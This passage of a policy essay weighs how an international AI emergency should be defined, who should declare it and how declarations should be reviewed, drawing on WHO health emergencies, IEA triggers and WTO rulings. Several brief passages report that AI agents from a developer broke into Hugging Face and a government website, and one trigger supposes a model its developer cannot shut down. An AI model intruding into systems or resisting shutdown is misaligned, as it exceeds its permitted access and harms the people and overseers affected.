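If fewer than about 11% of real emergencies are unlisted, the list is better than the standard no matter how harmful a missed emergency is, because officials using the list would declare more of the real emergencies and raise fewer false alarms. The case for the standard therefore depends on states being fairly bad at predicting what will go wrong.

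The share of real emergencies among the candidates matters even more. If only 10 of the 1,000 events were real, a miss would have to be about 47 times as bad as a false alarm for the open-ended standard to be the better choice, because officials would have many more chances to raise false alarms. In the test of the health regulations by Edelstein and colleagues, 26% of the disease events were of international concern. At that rate, a miss would need to be only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The share depends partly on who screens events before they reach the decision-maker, so good screening could improve the results of an open-ended standard more than better wording would.

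Edelstein and colleagues argue for tolerating many false positives under Annex 2 to avoid misses, as long as governments do not report too many events. This makes sense for notification. But if officials declared AI emergencies as readily as Annex 2 flagged diseases in that test, they would wrongly declare 62% of the events that were not emergencies. They would miss very few real emergencies, but this would be better than using the list only if a miss did more than 16 times as much harm as a false alarm.

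The model also treats every miss as equally harmful. If some emergencies are much worse than others, *q* should be the unlisted share of the preventable harm rather than of the events. States might fail to list 30% of emergencies but still list the kinds that do 95% of the harm, in which case the list would be better no matter how bad a miss is. But the worst emergency might be one that nobody thought of.

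### Adding a general clause

Suppose that under a list with a general clause, officials recognise 90% of listed emergencies and 80% of unlisted ones, or 87% overall, and wrongly declare an emergency in 6% of other events. In this model, that design leads to less harm than the closed list if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. It also produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the open-ended standard.

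But that result depends on the generous assumption that officials with a list would judge unlisted events as well as officials who had never had one. They might instead treat an event's absence from the list as a sign that it isn't serious. The last row of the table shows the result if they recognise only 30% of unlisted emergencies.

| Design | Real emergencies declared | Real emergencies missed | False alarms | False share of declarations |
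|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 63 | 37 | 18 | 22% |
| Open-ended standard | 80 | 20 | 90 | 53% |
| List with general clause | 87 | 13 | 54 | 38% |
| List with general clause, unlisted events neglected | 72 | 28 | 54 | 43% |

With that much neglect, the open-ended standard is better than the combined design if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the closed list is better if a miss is less than 4 times as bad. The combined design is therefore the best choice only when the ratio is between 4 and 4.5, a range too narrow for anyone to be confident of being in it. The combined design would keep its advantage over the standard on both kinds of error only if officials recognised at least 57% of unlisted emergencies.

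Some evidence suggests that categories can cause this kind of neglect. In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, Honigsbaum (2017) used internal WHO documents and interviews to explain why the agency was slow to recognise the danger of Ebola in West Africa. He argues that by 2014 health officials saw Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a typical emerging infection or potential biological weapon, so they paid it little attention just as it was crossing borders. Yet Ebola was on Annex 2's list of diseases that governments must always assess. Officials' informal categories seem to have mattered more than the formal list, so leaving out the list would not necessarily prevent neglect.

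The model may also be too favourable to the standard. As Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, people who design thresholds tend to cover the types of harm that already have definitions. They are therefore more likely to leave out large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Without agreed definitions, officials would also struggle to recognise these harms under an open-ended standard. If officials using the standard recognised only half of the unlisted emergencies, and still 80% of the rest, a miss would have to be as bad as nine false alarms to justify the standard.

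### How often would anyone use the list?

Criteria also take effort to write and apply, even if officials never make a mistake. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis of these costs. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to decide in advance what they should cover, while standards take more work to apply because people have to work out what they mean in each case.

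A rule has to be written only once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case. Kaplow therefore argued that rules are the better choice when similar cases happen often. Suppose a precise trigger takes 50 more days of expert work to draft than a general standard, but saves ten days of argument each time someone applies it. After five cases, the trigger has saved as much time as it took to draft. If only one case ever happens, 40 days of work were wasted.

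AI emergencies will probably be rare, and the first few may have little in common, which favours an open-ended standard. WHO has declared only nine PHEICs since 2009, and if AI emergencies were equally infrequent, governments could spend years negotiating list entries that nobody ever used. But five of those nine were Ebola or mpox outbreaks, and an entry for Ebola written after the 2014 emergency would have been relevant twice more by 2026. Later AI emergencies might also resemble earlier ones, especially if attackers copied a method that had worked.

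The speed of AI development further weakens the case for rules, because drafters would have to keep redoing their work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Kaplow's analysis to technology law and argues that the cost of making rules becomes a liability when conditions change quickly, since it discourages lawmakers from adapting them. The small number of companies involved also weakens the case for rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which asks how specific the regulation of advanced AI should be, points out that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any time. If only a handful of companies have to work out what a standard means for them, the total cost is much lower than if every driver in a country had to.

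But counting declarations understates how often people would use a list. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily determine how it applies to what they plan to do. A developer could check the list's triggers before every major test of a model, even if no emergency ever happened. A list could then justify the work of writing it by preventing emergencies.

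Delay also does more harm in a crisis. Ten days of argument about a speeding fine add some lawyers' fees, but if an AI system is still spreading, the harm done in those ten days could far outweigh the effort of drafting a definition. This is a good reason to define a few fast-moving emergencies in advance, even if they are very unlikely.

### Will anyone believe the next alarm?

How sure an official should be before declaring an emergency also depends on the harm each error would do. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper about sorting cybersecurity alerts, gives a formula for the threshold. The official should raise the alarm when the probability of a real emergency is at least *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed emergency. The threshold is about 19% if a miss does 4.2 times as much harm as a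 false alarm, and 1% if it does 99 times as much.

The paper also recommends escalating very uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold. This is reasonable for security analysts, who can look at an alert and move on. But an official who declared an international emergency whenever the probability reached 1% might be wrong dozens of times in a row, and governments would stop listening long before a real emergency.

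A false alarm can also make the next real alarm less effective, which the formula leaves out because it treats each false alarm as separate. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared places with different false-alarm rates. It found strong evidence that more false alarms in an area led to more deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Surveys have produced more mixed results, partly because residents disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

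Unlike households hearing a tornado warning, governments have experts who can look at the evidence behind a declaration. But people in parts of the United States hear tornado warnings every year and can learn how reliable they are, while governments might see one AI declaration in several years. If the first one were a false alarm, the system's false alarm rate would be 100% until the next.

WHO had something like this experience with its first PHEIC, for swine flu in 2009. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that critics blamed the declaration for causing unnecessary fear and that several countries did not follow WHO's recommendations. In May 2014, the opinion article *It is Unlikely That Influenza Viruses Will Cause a Pandemic Again* compared WHO's flu alerts to the boy who cried wolf and warned that people might not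 believe an alert about a virus such as Ebola. The article mainly criticized WHO's separate six-phase pandemic scale, but few members of the public would have known the difference.

The swine flu virus was new and spreading between countries, so it may have needed a coordinated response even though most cases were mild. It was therefore not clearly a false alarm in the sense used here. Even a declaration that is correct on the evidence available can damage an organisation's credibility.

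The criticism may also have made WHO's leaders more cautious. Kekulé (2015), in *Learning from Ebola Virus*, notes that critics had accused the Director-General, Margaret Chan, of alarmism over swine flu before she faced the West African Ebola outbreak. He argues that the outbreak met the definition of a PHEIC in March 2014, but she did not declare one until August. It is hard to tell how much the earlier criticism mattered, because any of three other facts he reports could have reassured an official who had never been accused of alarmism. Previous Ebola outbreaks had died out within two or three months, the affected governments sent WHO misleadingly low case numbers, and an American contractor had found no Ebola in more than 160 samples from Sierra Leone.

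A small loss of credibility could change the model's result. Suppose that false alarms under the standard led governments to ignore a tenth of its correct declarations, while they heeded every declaration under the list. Only 72 of the standard's 80 correct declarations would then do any good, and a miss would have to be as bad as eight false alarms, rather than 4.2, for the standard to do as well as the list. If governments ignored a fifth, a miss would have to be as bad as 72 false alarms. More than half of the standard's declarations in the example are false, so such losses seem quite possible.

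### Late, irreversible and dishonest decisions

The same arithmetic applies to delay. The 2014 Ebola declaration would count as a success in the model, because WHO eventually made it. But by Kekulé's count, at least 4,600 people died between June and October, and some of them might have lived if the declaration had come in the spring. If arguments over a vague standard delayed declarations enough to lose a tenth of their benefit, a miss would again have to do as much harm as eight false alarms. The list could be slower, though, if officials had to prove that an event exactly matched an entry.

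A delay matters most when the harm is irreversible. Gomez and colleagues divide irreversibility into separate questions, including whether responders can contain the incident, regain control of the system, repair the technical damage and restore society to its previous state. If criminals steal a model's weights and post copies online, the developer can fix its own security within days, but nobody can recall the copies. A false alarm is usually easier to undo, since governments can withdraw a declaration and restart services. Officials should therefore accept a higher risk of a false alarm when waiting for better evidence would allow permanent harm. They should be more cautious about permanent measures, such as ordering a company to delete a model.

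Deliberate abuse fits the model least well. A 10% false-alarm rate assumes honest mistakes, which would affect friends and rivals alike. A government that wanted to hurt a competitor would choose the moment and the target, so each false declaration could do far more harm than an honest mistake. Officials can also refuse to declare a real emergency to please someone, as seems to have happened under the health regulations, which would lower the share of emergencies they recognise.

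## Who should declare an AI emergency

How easily a government could abuse an emergency power depends partly on who holds it. The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether to declare an international health emergency, and in July 2022 he declared one over mpox even though most of his expert advisers opposed it.

### Nine against six

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox, and most outbreaks before 2022 were in Central and West Africa. In May of that year it began spreading quickly in Europe and the Americas, mainly among men who have sex with men. When WHO's Emergency Committee met on 23 June, there were about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. The committee advised that the outbreak was not yet a PHEIC, although a few members disagreed.

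The committee met again on 21 July and could not reach a consensus. WHO's Director-General, Tedros, told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. Opponents pointed out that WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June, that few patients were severely ill and that the vast majority of cases were still in one group. They also worried that a declaration would increase stigma. Supporters thought that the outbreak met the legal definition and that countries were probably undercounting cases. They also cited a moral duty to use every available tool, because the group with most of the cases had also been the first to suffer from HIV.

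Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, when WHO knew of five deaths and more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. He went through the considerations the Regulations require and treated the committee's disagreement as one of them. No Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC without the committee's support.

Reported cases peaked in August and then fell. It is hard to tell whether the declaration helped by getting governments to take vaccination seriously, or whether the outbreak was about to decline anyway because men at risk were already changing their behaviour. But a body that needed a majority would not have declared an emergency, while Tedros did so within two days.

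The same power would let an official declare an AI emergency on weak evidence, against the advice of most experts. In the mpox case, at least, WHO published the arguments on both sides, so anyone could judge Tedros's reasons for going against the majority.

### Who gains power from a list

Both sides of the mpox committee had the same case numbers but disagreed about whether they met a broad standard, so the decision depended on Tedros's judgement. If a closed list had included "mpox in more than 20 countries outside Africa", he would have had to declare an emergency in June, whatever he thought of the danger. Much of his power would have gone to the governments that tested patients and reported the results.

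AI companies would usually have the power to determine whether a listed trigger had been met, because they supply the facts. If a trigger were "a developer cannot shut down its model", the developer could largely decide whether an emergency existed by choosing what to report. States that choose a closed list therefore need an independent investigator more than an official with good judgment. States that choose an open-ended standard need both, because an official cannot judge unreported facts.

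A broad standard gives a single official so much power because nobody else has to agree. If a council with vetoes applied the same standard, its most reluctant member would have the most power, since that member could always argue that an event was not severe enough. A closed list would make this argument harder to defend, but members could still refuse to vote for a declaration.

### Five candidates

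| Candidate | Speed | Technical competence | Independence | Acceptance in Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Fast if acting alone | Low without outside experts | Moderate | Low in Washington, probably higher in Beijing |
| Security Council | Fast if the permanent members agree | Low | Low if a permanent member is involved | Fairly high, because both have a veto |
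| Head of a new agency | Fast, but only once the agency exists | Potentially high | Potentially high | Low in Washington, uncertain in Beijing |
| Network of national AI institutes | Fast at testing, slower at joint decisions | High | Varies, because institutes belong to governments | Uncertain |
| Washington and Beijing directly | Potentially very fast | Depends on who answers | Very low | High |

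No candidate does well in every column. The hardest conflict to resolve is between the last two columns, because the United States and China are most likely to accept a decision-maker they can control.

### The Secretary-General's Emergency Platform

The UN Secretary-General can already raise an alarm under Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed. The Secretary-General could issue a similarly quick warning about AI, but it might also achieve little.

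Guterres had asked for a broader power in a March 2023 policy brief, which proposed that the General Assembly give him standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in response to a "complex global shock". This meant an event that severely disrupted life for a significant proportion of the world's population and had secondary effects in several sectors. The brief's examples included pandemics with cascading effects, destructive activity in cyberspace and unforeseen "black swan" events. The list was not exhaustive, so a large AI failure could have qualified.

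The platform would have been a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others, rather than a new permanent organisation. Guterres would have consulted the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, among others, before deciding to convene it. It would have operated for a limited period, which he could have extended. Participants would have committed to help, but the platform could not have ordered a government to do anything.

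States accepted only part of this in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. They kept a similar definition of a complex global shock, adding that it must affect a significant proportion of countries. They supported the Secretary-General's role in convening governments during crises but did not give him standing authority to activate a platform. Instead, they asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states.

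States could therefore agree on a broad description of an emergency but would not let one official decide when it applied, even though the official could have done little more than call people together. That is a bad sign for proposals to give the Secretary-General a similar power over AI, including Truby's, which would have the UN coordinate the response to AI emergencies.

The Secretary-General's independence is also limited. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, and the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. A Secretary-General hoping for a second term might hesitate to declare an emergency over an American or Chinese model. Guterres is stepping down after a decade. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. That choice would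 matter even more if the successor could declare emergencies under a broad standard.

The Secretary-General would also need technical advice. The UN has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which published an account of the Hugging Face attack in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That was about two months after the attack. The panel could help review a decision, but an official facing an emergency would need advice within hours.

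### The Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the subject fell within the Council's mandate because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. That argument does not cover accidental failures. Many members said the Council's work should not intrude on other UN agencies, according to an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD.

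The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. In 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. Critics sometimes describe the Council as too slow for AI, and Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* says that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams".

The American and Chinese vetoes are a bigger problem than the Council's procedures. The Charter requires a country to abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes on whether there is a threat to the peace under Article 39.

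China seems more willing than the United States to involve the UN. According to The Indian Express, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries needed to keep improving regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue, however, that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If they are right, China could support giving a UN body the power to declare emergencies while denying it the evidence it would need to declare one involving a Chinese model.

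### A new agency

Finland and Norway's call for controls on advanced AI left the choice of institution open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Greek outlet Infocom. But he did not want other countries' reservations about the UN to hold up the initiative. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted the G7 and the G20 to take a larger role because they are more focused.

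A dedicated agency could have its own emergency procedures and a staff who understand AI. Its head could consult experts and then decide whether to declare an emergency, as the WHO Director-General does. But this would work only if companies and governments shared information, and an agency without the United States or China as members would struggle to obtain it.

States can create institutions fairly quickly after a shock. The IPS Journal article mentions the International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments set up in 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. The IEA's founding treaty also set an unusual procedure for emergencies. If the agency's staff found that members had lost, or could expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their consumption, emergency measures would follow unless a special majority of members voted against them.

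An AI agency could copy that voting rule. Its staff would establish that a listed event had occurred, and the declaration would go ahead unless a majority of governments voted to stop it. That would make it much harder for one government to block a finding about its own company. But during the Gulf War in 1991, IEA members released oil under a more flexible plan instead of relying on the formal trigger. A fixed trigger may be most useful for guaranteeing action when governments would otherwise hesitate, while leaving them free to act sooner.

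The IPS Journal article suggests another way to limit obstruction. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, members approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so a single objection cannot block an assessment. If an AI agency used the same rule, the United States alone could not block a finding about OpenAI, but it could with the support of one ally.

The agency would also need officials to contact in each country. As the article points out, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries. AI has no equivalent group of officials, so during an emergency the agency might reach a technology ministry in one country, an intelligence service in another and nobody with relevant powers in a third.

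### National AI institutes

Several governments already have institutes that test advanced models. Wilkinson and colleagues want to give these institutes formal roles in responding to crises, because the institutes have agreements with leading developers and experience working together. They also recommend that countries that already trust each other form rapid-response teams of technical experts. Such a team could help a government work out whether a failure came from a model, a cyberattack or something else.

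Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under "pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". A government might use them to demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on an AI service or contact foreign counterparts. Courts and other bodies would oversee their use. The proposal supports using lists of triggers within a country, but it does not show that a network of institutes should declare international emergencies.

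The institutes would be better at establishing facts than at making political decisions. Their staff can test whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, but they have no special authority to decide whether Kenya and Brazil need to coordinate a response. The institutes also belong to governments. The American one is part of the Commerce Department, so its leaders might find it hard to publish findings that embarrass the White House or damage a major American company.

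Sharing the work among institutes could reduce this problem. If the rules required four institutes to examine the evidence, including two from countries without a leading AI developer, no single government could suppress the result. A company could still refuse access to an institute outside its home country. The network would also need a way to work with China, which was not a founding member in 2024, because a finding that came only from America's allies would probably not convince the Chinese government.

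### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Direct contact is the only one of the five options that the United States and China have agreed on. In September they announced a channel for AI incidents but did not publish a definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what either side should do after an alert.

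The channel could be very useful even without a declaration. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A phone call could help within minutes, while a formal international finding might take days. But the caller would need to know what had happened, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended.

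The two governments also planned an exchange on AI in November. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

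Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but by early December there appeared to be no public confirmation that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue or that the incident channel was working. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

Bessent also gave a reason to worry about leaving the decision to the two rivals. He claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). He may have meant deliberate attacks, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website that summer. Governments that relied on Washington or Beijing to identify the source of an AI emergency might get the answer that best suited that country's interests.

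### Should any international body have this power?

The United States argues against any global control of AI, regardless of who would exercise it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council several reasons in September. These objections matter more than most because the United States could prevent an international body from learning much about many of the leading models.

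One reason is that an international official would probably have less information than the American officials who work with leading developers on testing new models and with industry on fixing security flaws. Kratsios pointed to this work, as reported in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express. A declaration might add little if the international official relied on the Americans for facts, and it might be wrong if the official overruled them.

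Critics can reply that a lack of expertise is a reason to hire experts. The IPS Journal article makes this argument, recommending that an international body have the staff and budget it needs. These resources would help the body interpret evidence, but they could not give it access to a company's private records. The American objection is therefore strongest if states would not require companies to share those records.

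Another reason is accountability. Kratsios argued that Americans' elected representatives should legislate and regulate for them, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. If an international official wrongly declared an emergency, an American company might lose customers, but American voters could not remove the official. But people in other countries have a similar complaint, because they cannot vote for the American officials whose decisions about AI affect them.

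Kratsios had also warned in February against subjecting AI adoption to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. A central declaration could spread one official's mistake to many governments at once. If each government decided for itself, one could overreact while the others kept their AI services running and learned from its mistake.

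Opponents of an international power to declare an AI emergency can also argue that it would achieve little. Governments could issue much the same warning as an advisory declaration themselves, and the countries that host the leading developers would be unlikely to join a system that let an international body restrict models. WHO's declarations are mainly advisory but can still attract attention and help to organise a response, though the effect of a similar power over AI would be harder to predict.

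The United States has still shown some openness to cooperation. Frudd reported that after meeting Xi in November, Trump said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His administration also agreed to the incident channel. It might accept a duty to share warnings even if it would never let an international official declare an emergency.

### National declarations with shared notification

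States could build on that by agreeing to notify one another of serious incidents while leaving each government to decide whether to declare an emergency. The country where a developer was based would tell the others what it knew, including the model involved and any measures that had worked. Each government would then apply its own criteria and legal powers, so France might suspend a service in its hospitals while Japan decided that monitoring was enough.

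Nuclear safety already works somewhat like this. Under the notification convention that states adopted after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, information can go through the IAEA, but governments decide how to protect their own people. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres away. Both countries could act without waiting for international agreement on a distance, but people near the plant received conflicting advice.

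Governments could do most of what the experts and companies requested at the Security Council without giving anyone the power to declare an international emergency. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted notifications of incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

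National decisions can still have international effects. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that US government action made two of America's most capable AI models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Foreign users lost access because of a decision their own governments had not made. An international declaration would not necessarily have prevented this, but a duty to consult could at least have given other governments a chance to explain how the shutdown would affect them.

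The opposite problem, that the government best placed to act might see no emergency, could be worse. Suppose an American model caused payment systems to fail in Kenya, Peru and Vietnam without affecting anyone in the United States. The three governments could declare national emergencies and disconnect the model. But only the developer could fix it for everyone, and the US government might not consider the failure urgent enough to demand a fix. Smaller governments might also lack the expertise to discover that the payment failures in their countries had the same cause.

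States could deal with part of this problem by linking national declarations. For example, if three countries declared emergencies over the same AI system within a week, an agreement could require the developer's home government to meet them within 24 hours and share what it knew. No international official would have to decide whether the situation was grave enough. But three allies could coordinate false declarations to harm a rival's company, so the rules might require the countries to come from different regions and publish their evidence.

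## How a declaration should be reviewed and ended

Even if governments published their evidence, some declarations would be wrong and others would outlast the emergency. An agreement would need a way to correct or end them. This matters most under an open-ended standard, because its wording does little to restrain the official who applies it. But a closed list needs safeguards too, since a faulty test result could meet one of its triggers.

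### What expires under the health regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months, but the emergency declaration does not. The Director-General must ask for the Emergency Committee's views before extending the recommendations, so in practice the deadline forces the committee to meet again.

Temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which gives them about two years at most. WHO has not treated this as a firm deadline. It was still issuing temporary recommendations on COVID-19 three years after declaring that emergency, and on polio after more than ten. WHO could argue that each revised set is new, but the limit would then have very little effect.

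A PHEIC ends when the Director-General finds that the event no longer meets the definition. The Regulations let only the state where the event occurred propose ending the PHEIC and present its case to the committee. That restriction would work badly for AI, because a model might come from a company in California, run on servers in Ireland and cause failures in Kenya. All three governments should be able to ask to end the emergency.

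No court reviews any of these decisions. A state's dispute with WHO about the Regulations goes to the World Health Assembly, WHO's own governing body. States can take disputes with one another to arbitration only if they have agreed to it.

### The dispute over swine flu

In June 2009, two months after declaring swine flu a PHEIC, WHO moved to phase 6, the highest level of its separate pandemic scale. Some governments had contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect at phase 6. When most cases turned out to be mild, critics accused WHO of rushing the announcement to enrich the manufacturers.

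WHO had made this suspicion easier to believe by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. The public learned only then that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO had considered serious enough to exclude them.

A WHO review committee examined the affair in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions. The committee also said WHO should be judged by what it knew at the time. In one early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, so officials had good reason to fear a severe pandemic.

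The finding carries some weight because the reviewers had unrestricted access to internal documents and questioned both manufacturers and critics. But Margaret Chan, the Director-General whose decisions they were reviewing, had appointed them. One of the original reviewers, John Mackenzie, also chaired the Emergency Committee and had to resign from the review partway through.

The review was much more critical of WHO's secrecy. WHO had meant to protect committee members from outside pressure, but had instead "fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". It had also consulted only some of the members before moving from phase 4 to phase 5. The reviewers recommended that WHO:

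- publish advisers' names and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them;
- let the public comment during a probationary period;
- set clear rules for disqualifying advisers and for making exceptions;
- invite every committee member to all major deliberations;
- appoint an ethics officer.

The committee's discussions could stay confidential, so that members would speak freely. The reviewers thought this made openness about appointments more important.

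An AI committee would have even more trouble finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access. Excluding them all would leave the committee badly informed. There would be no time for public comment once an emergency had begun, so states should vet a roster of advisers beforehand. An engineer with shares in a developer could then explain how its model works but not advise on whether to declare an emergency over it.

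In the vaccine contracts, governments and companies had tied large payments to a WHO label, and WHO could not remove that link during the pandemic. Insurers or cloud providers might similarly write contracts that take effect when someone declares an AI emergency. The official responsible for the declaration would then face pressure over payments outside the treaty.

### Publishing the case against

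The health regulations let members of a review committee, which has months to work, attach their disagreements to its report. The Emergency Committee, where protecting dissent matters more, need only produce a brief summary of its deliberations. WHO published both sides' arguments over mpox in 2022, but a future Director-General could publish much less.

In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath included "forced dissent" among his principles for improving decisions of this kind. For AI, a committee member could be assigned to write the best case against the proposed decision, to be published alongside it. If the official planned to declare an emergency over a failure in four countries' hospitals, the dissenter might argue that the cause was a faulty network the hospitals shared rather than AI. Writing this case would take a few hours and give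 later reviewers specific claims to check. Assigned dissent could become a formality, though, so the committee should also publish any disagreements that members raised on their own.

The official should also publish reasons for refusing to declare an emergency, since WHO's record contains more evidence of political reluctance to declare emergencies than of invented ones. An agreement could let any five states demand a written finding on each criterion within 48 hours. The official could still refuse to declare an emergency, but would have to respond to the demand.

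### Accountability without a court

*The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) explains why legal action against WHO is difficult. Only states can be parties to contested cases at the International Court of Justice. The court can give an advisory opinion about an international organisation, but cannot enforce it. National courts have dismissed cases against international organisations on grounds of immunity. The law is even less developed on whether an organisation is responsible for *failing* to use an emergency power.

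They therefore put more hope in inquiries after the event, inside and outside the organisation. These have no legal consequences, but they can damage WHO's reputation, and governments are less likely to follow its advice if they stop trusting it. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, for example, questioned WHO officials about swine flu in 2010 and called for more transparency. The Regulatory Review's *Increasing the Legitimacy of the World Health Organization* (2020) suggests strengthening WHO's internal "administrative law" on matters such as transparency, participation and proportionality.

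An inquiry can easily overlook the conduct of whoever declared the emergency. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal complain that WHO's review committee on COVID-19, in its section on accountability, discussed only whether states had complied with the Regulations, not how WHO had used its own powers. An AI agreement should require reviewers to examine the declaring official as well as the company and governments involved.

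Governments can also hold an organisation accountable by withholding money, but this gives the most influence to the largest donors, who may object to a correct decision. It would be especially dangerous for an AI body that depended on American or Chinese funding. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal warn that letting every dissatisfied government start a formal inquiry could paralyse the organisation. A single automatic review after each declaration, by reviewers whom the declaring official did not choose, would avoid both problems.

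Reviewers' recommendations can also take years to have any effect. The 2011 committee asked for an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Five years after the H1N1 pandemic, its chair, Harvey Fineberg, knew of no steps towards creating one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg: 5 years after H1N1, world still not ready for pandemic*. WHO set up a contingency fund in 2015, after the West African Ebola epidemic.

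### Can judges review the word "emergency"?

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade combines a closed list with an open-ended standard. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action falls into one of several categories. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) sets out these categories, which include nuclear materials, the arms trade, and measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The last category attaches a general clause to a listed item, war.

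Russia relied on the exception after restricting Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel had no jurisdiction to evaluate the restrictions once Russia had invoked the exception. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel disagreed. It decided that whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel, and that the words "which it considers" did not let Russia judge this for itself.

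The panel then defined an "emergency in international relations" as a situation involving armed conflict, a danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disagreements are not enough. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified.

The panel was more lenient about the measures. Russia had to state its security interests in good faith, and its restrictions had to be at least a plausible way of protecting them. The panel found the restrictions plausible and ruled in Russia's favor.

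A sceptic could conclude that such review is too weak to matter. A commentator in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) thought that the United States might also meet the test when defending its steel and aluminium tariffs, and that it would probably ignore a ruling against it. In December 2022, WTO panels instead found that the tariffs did not respond to an emergency in international relations, because excess steel production was not a grave enough problem. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs, as the commentator had expected.

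Judges can therefore distinguish real emergencies from pretexts when the legal wording is very broad, even if they cannot make a powerful government obey. They are also slow, as Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016 and the panel's report came out in April 2019. A panel reviewing an AI declaration would need a deadline of days or weeks and a narrower task, such as deciding whether the official had a reasonable basis for each finding.

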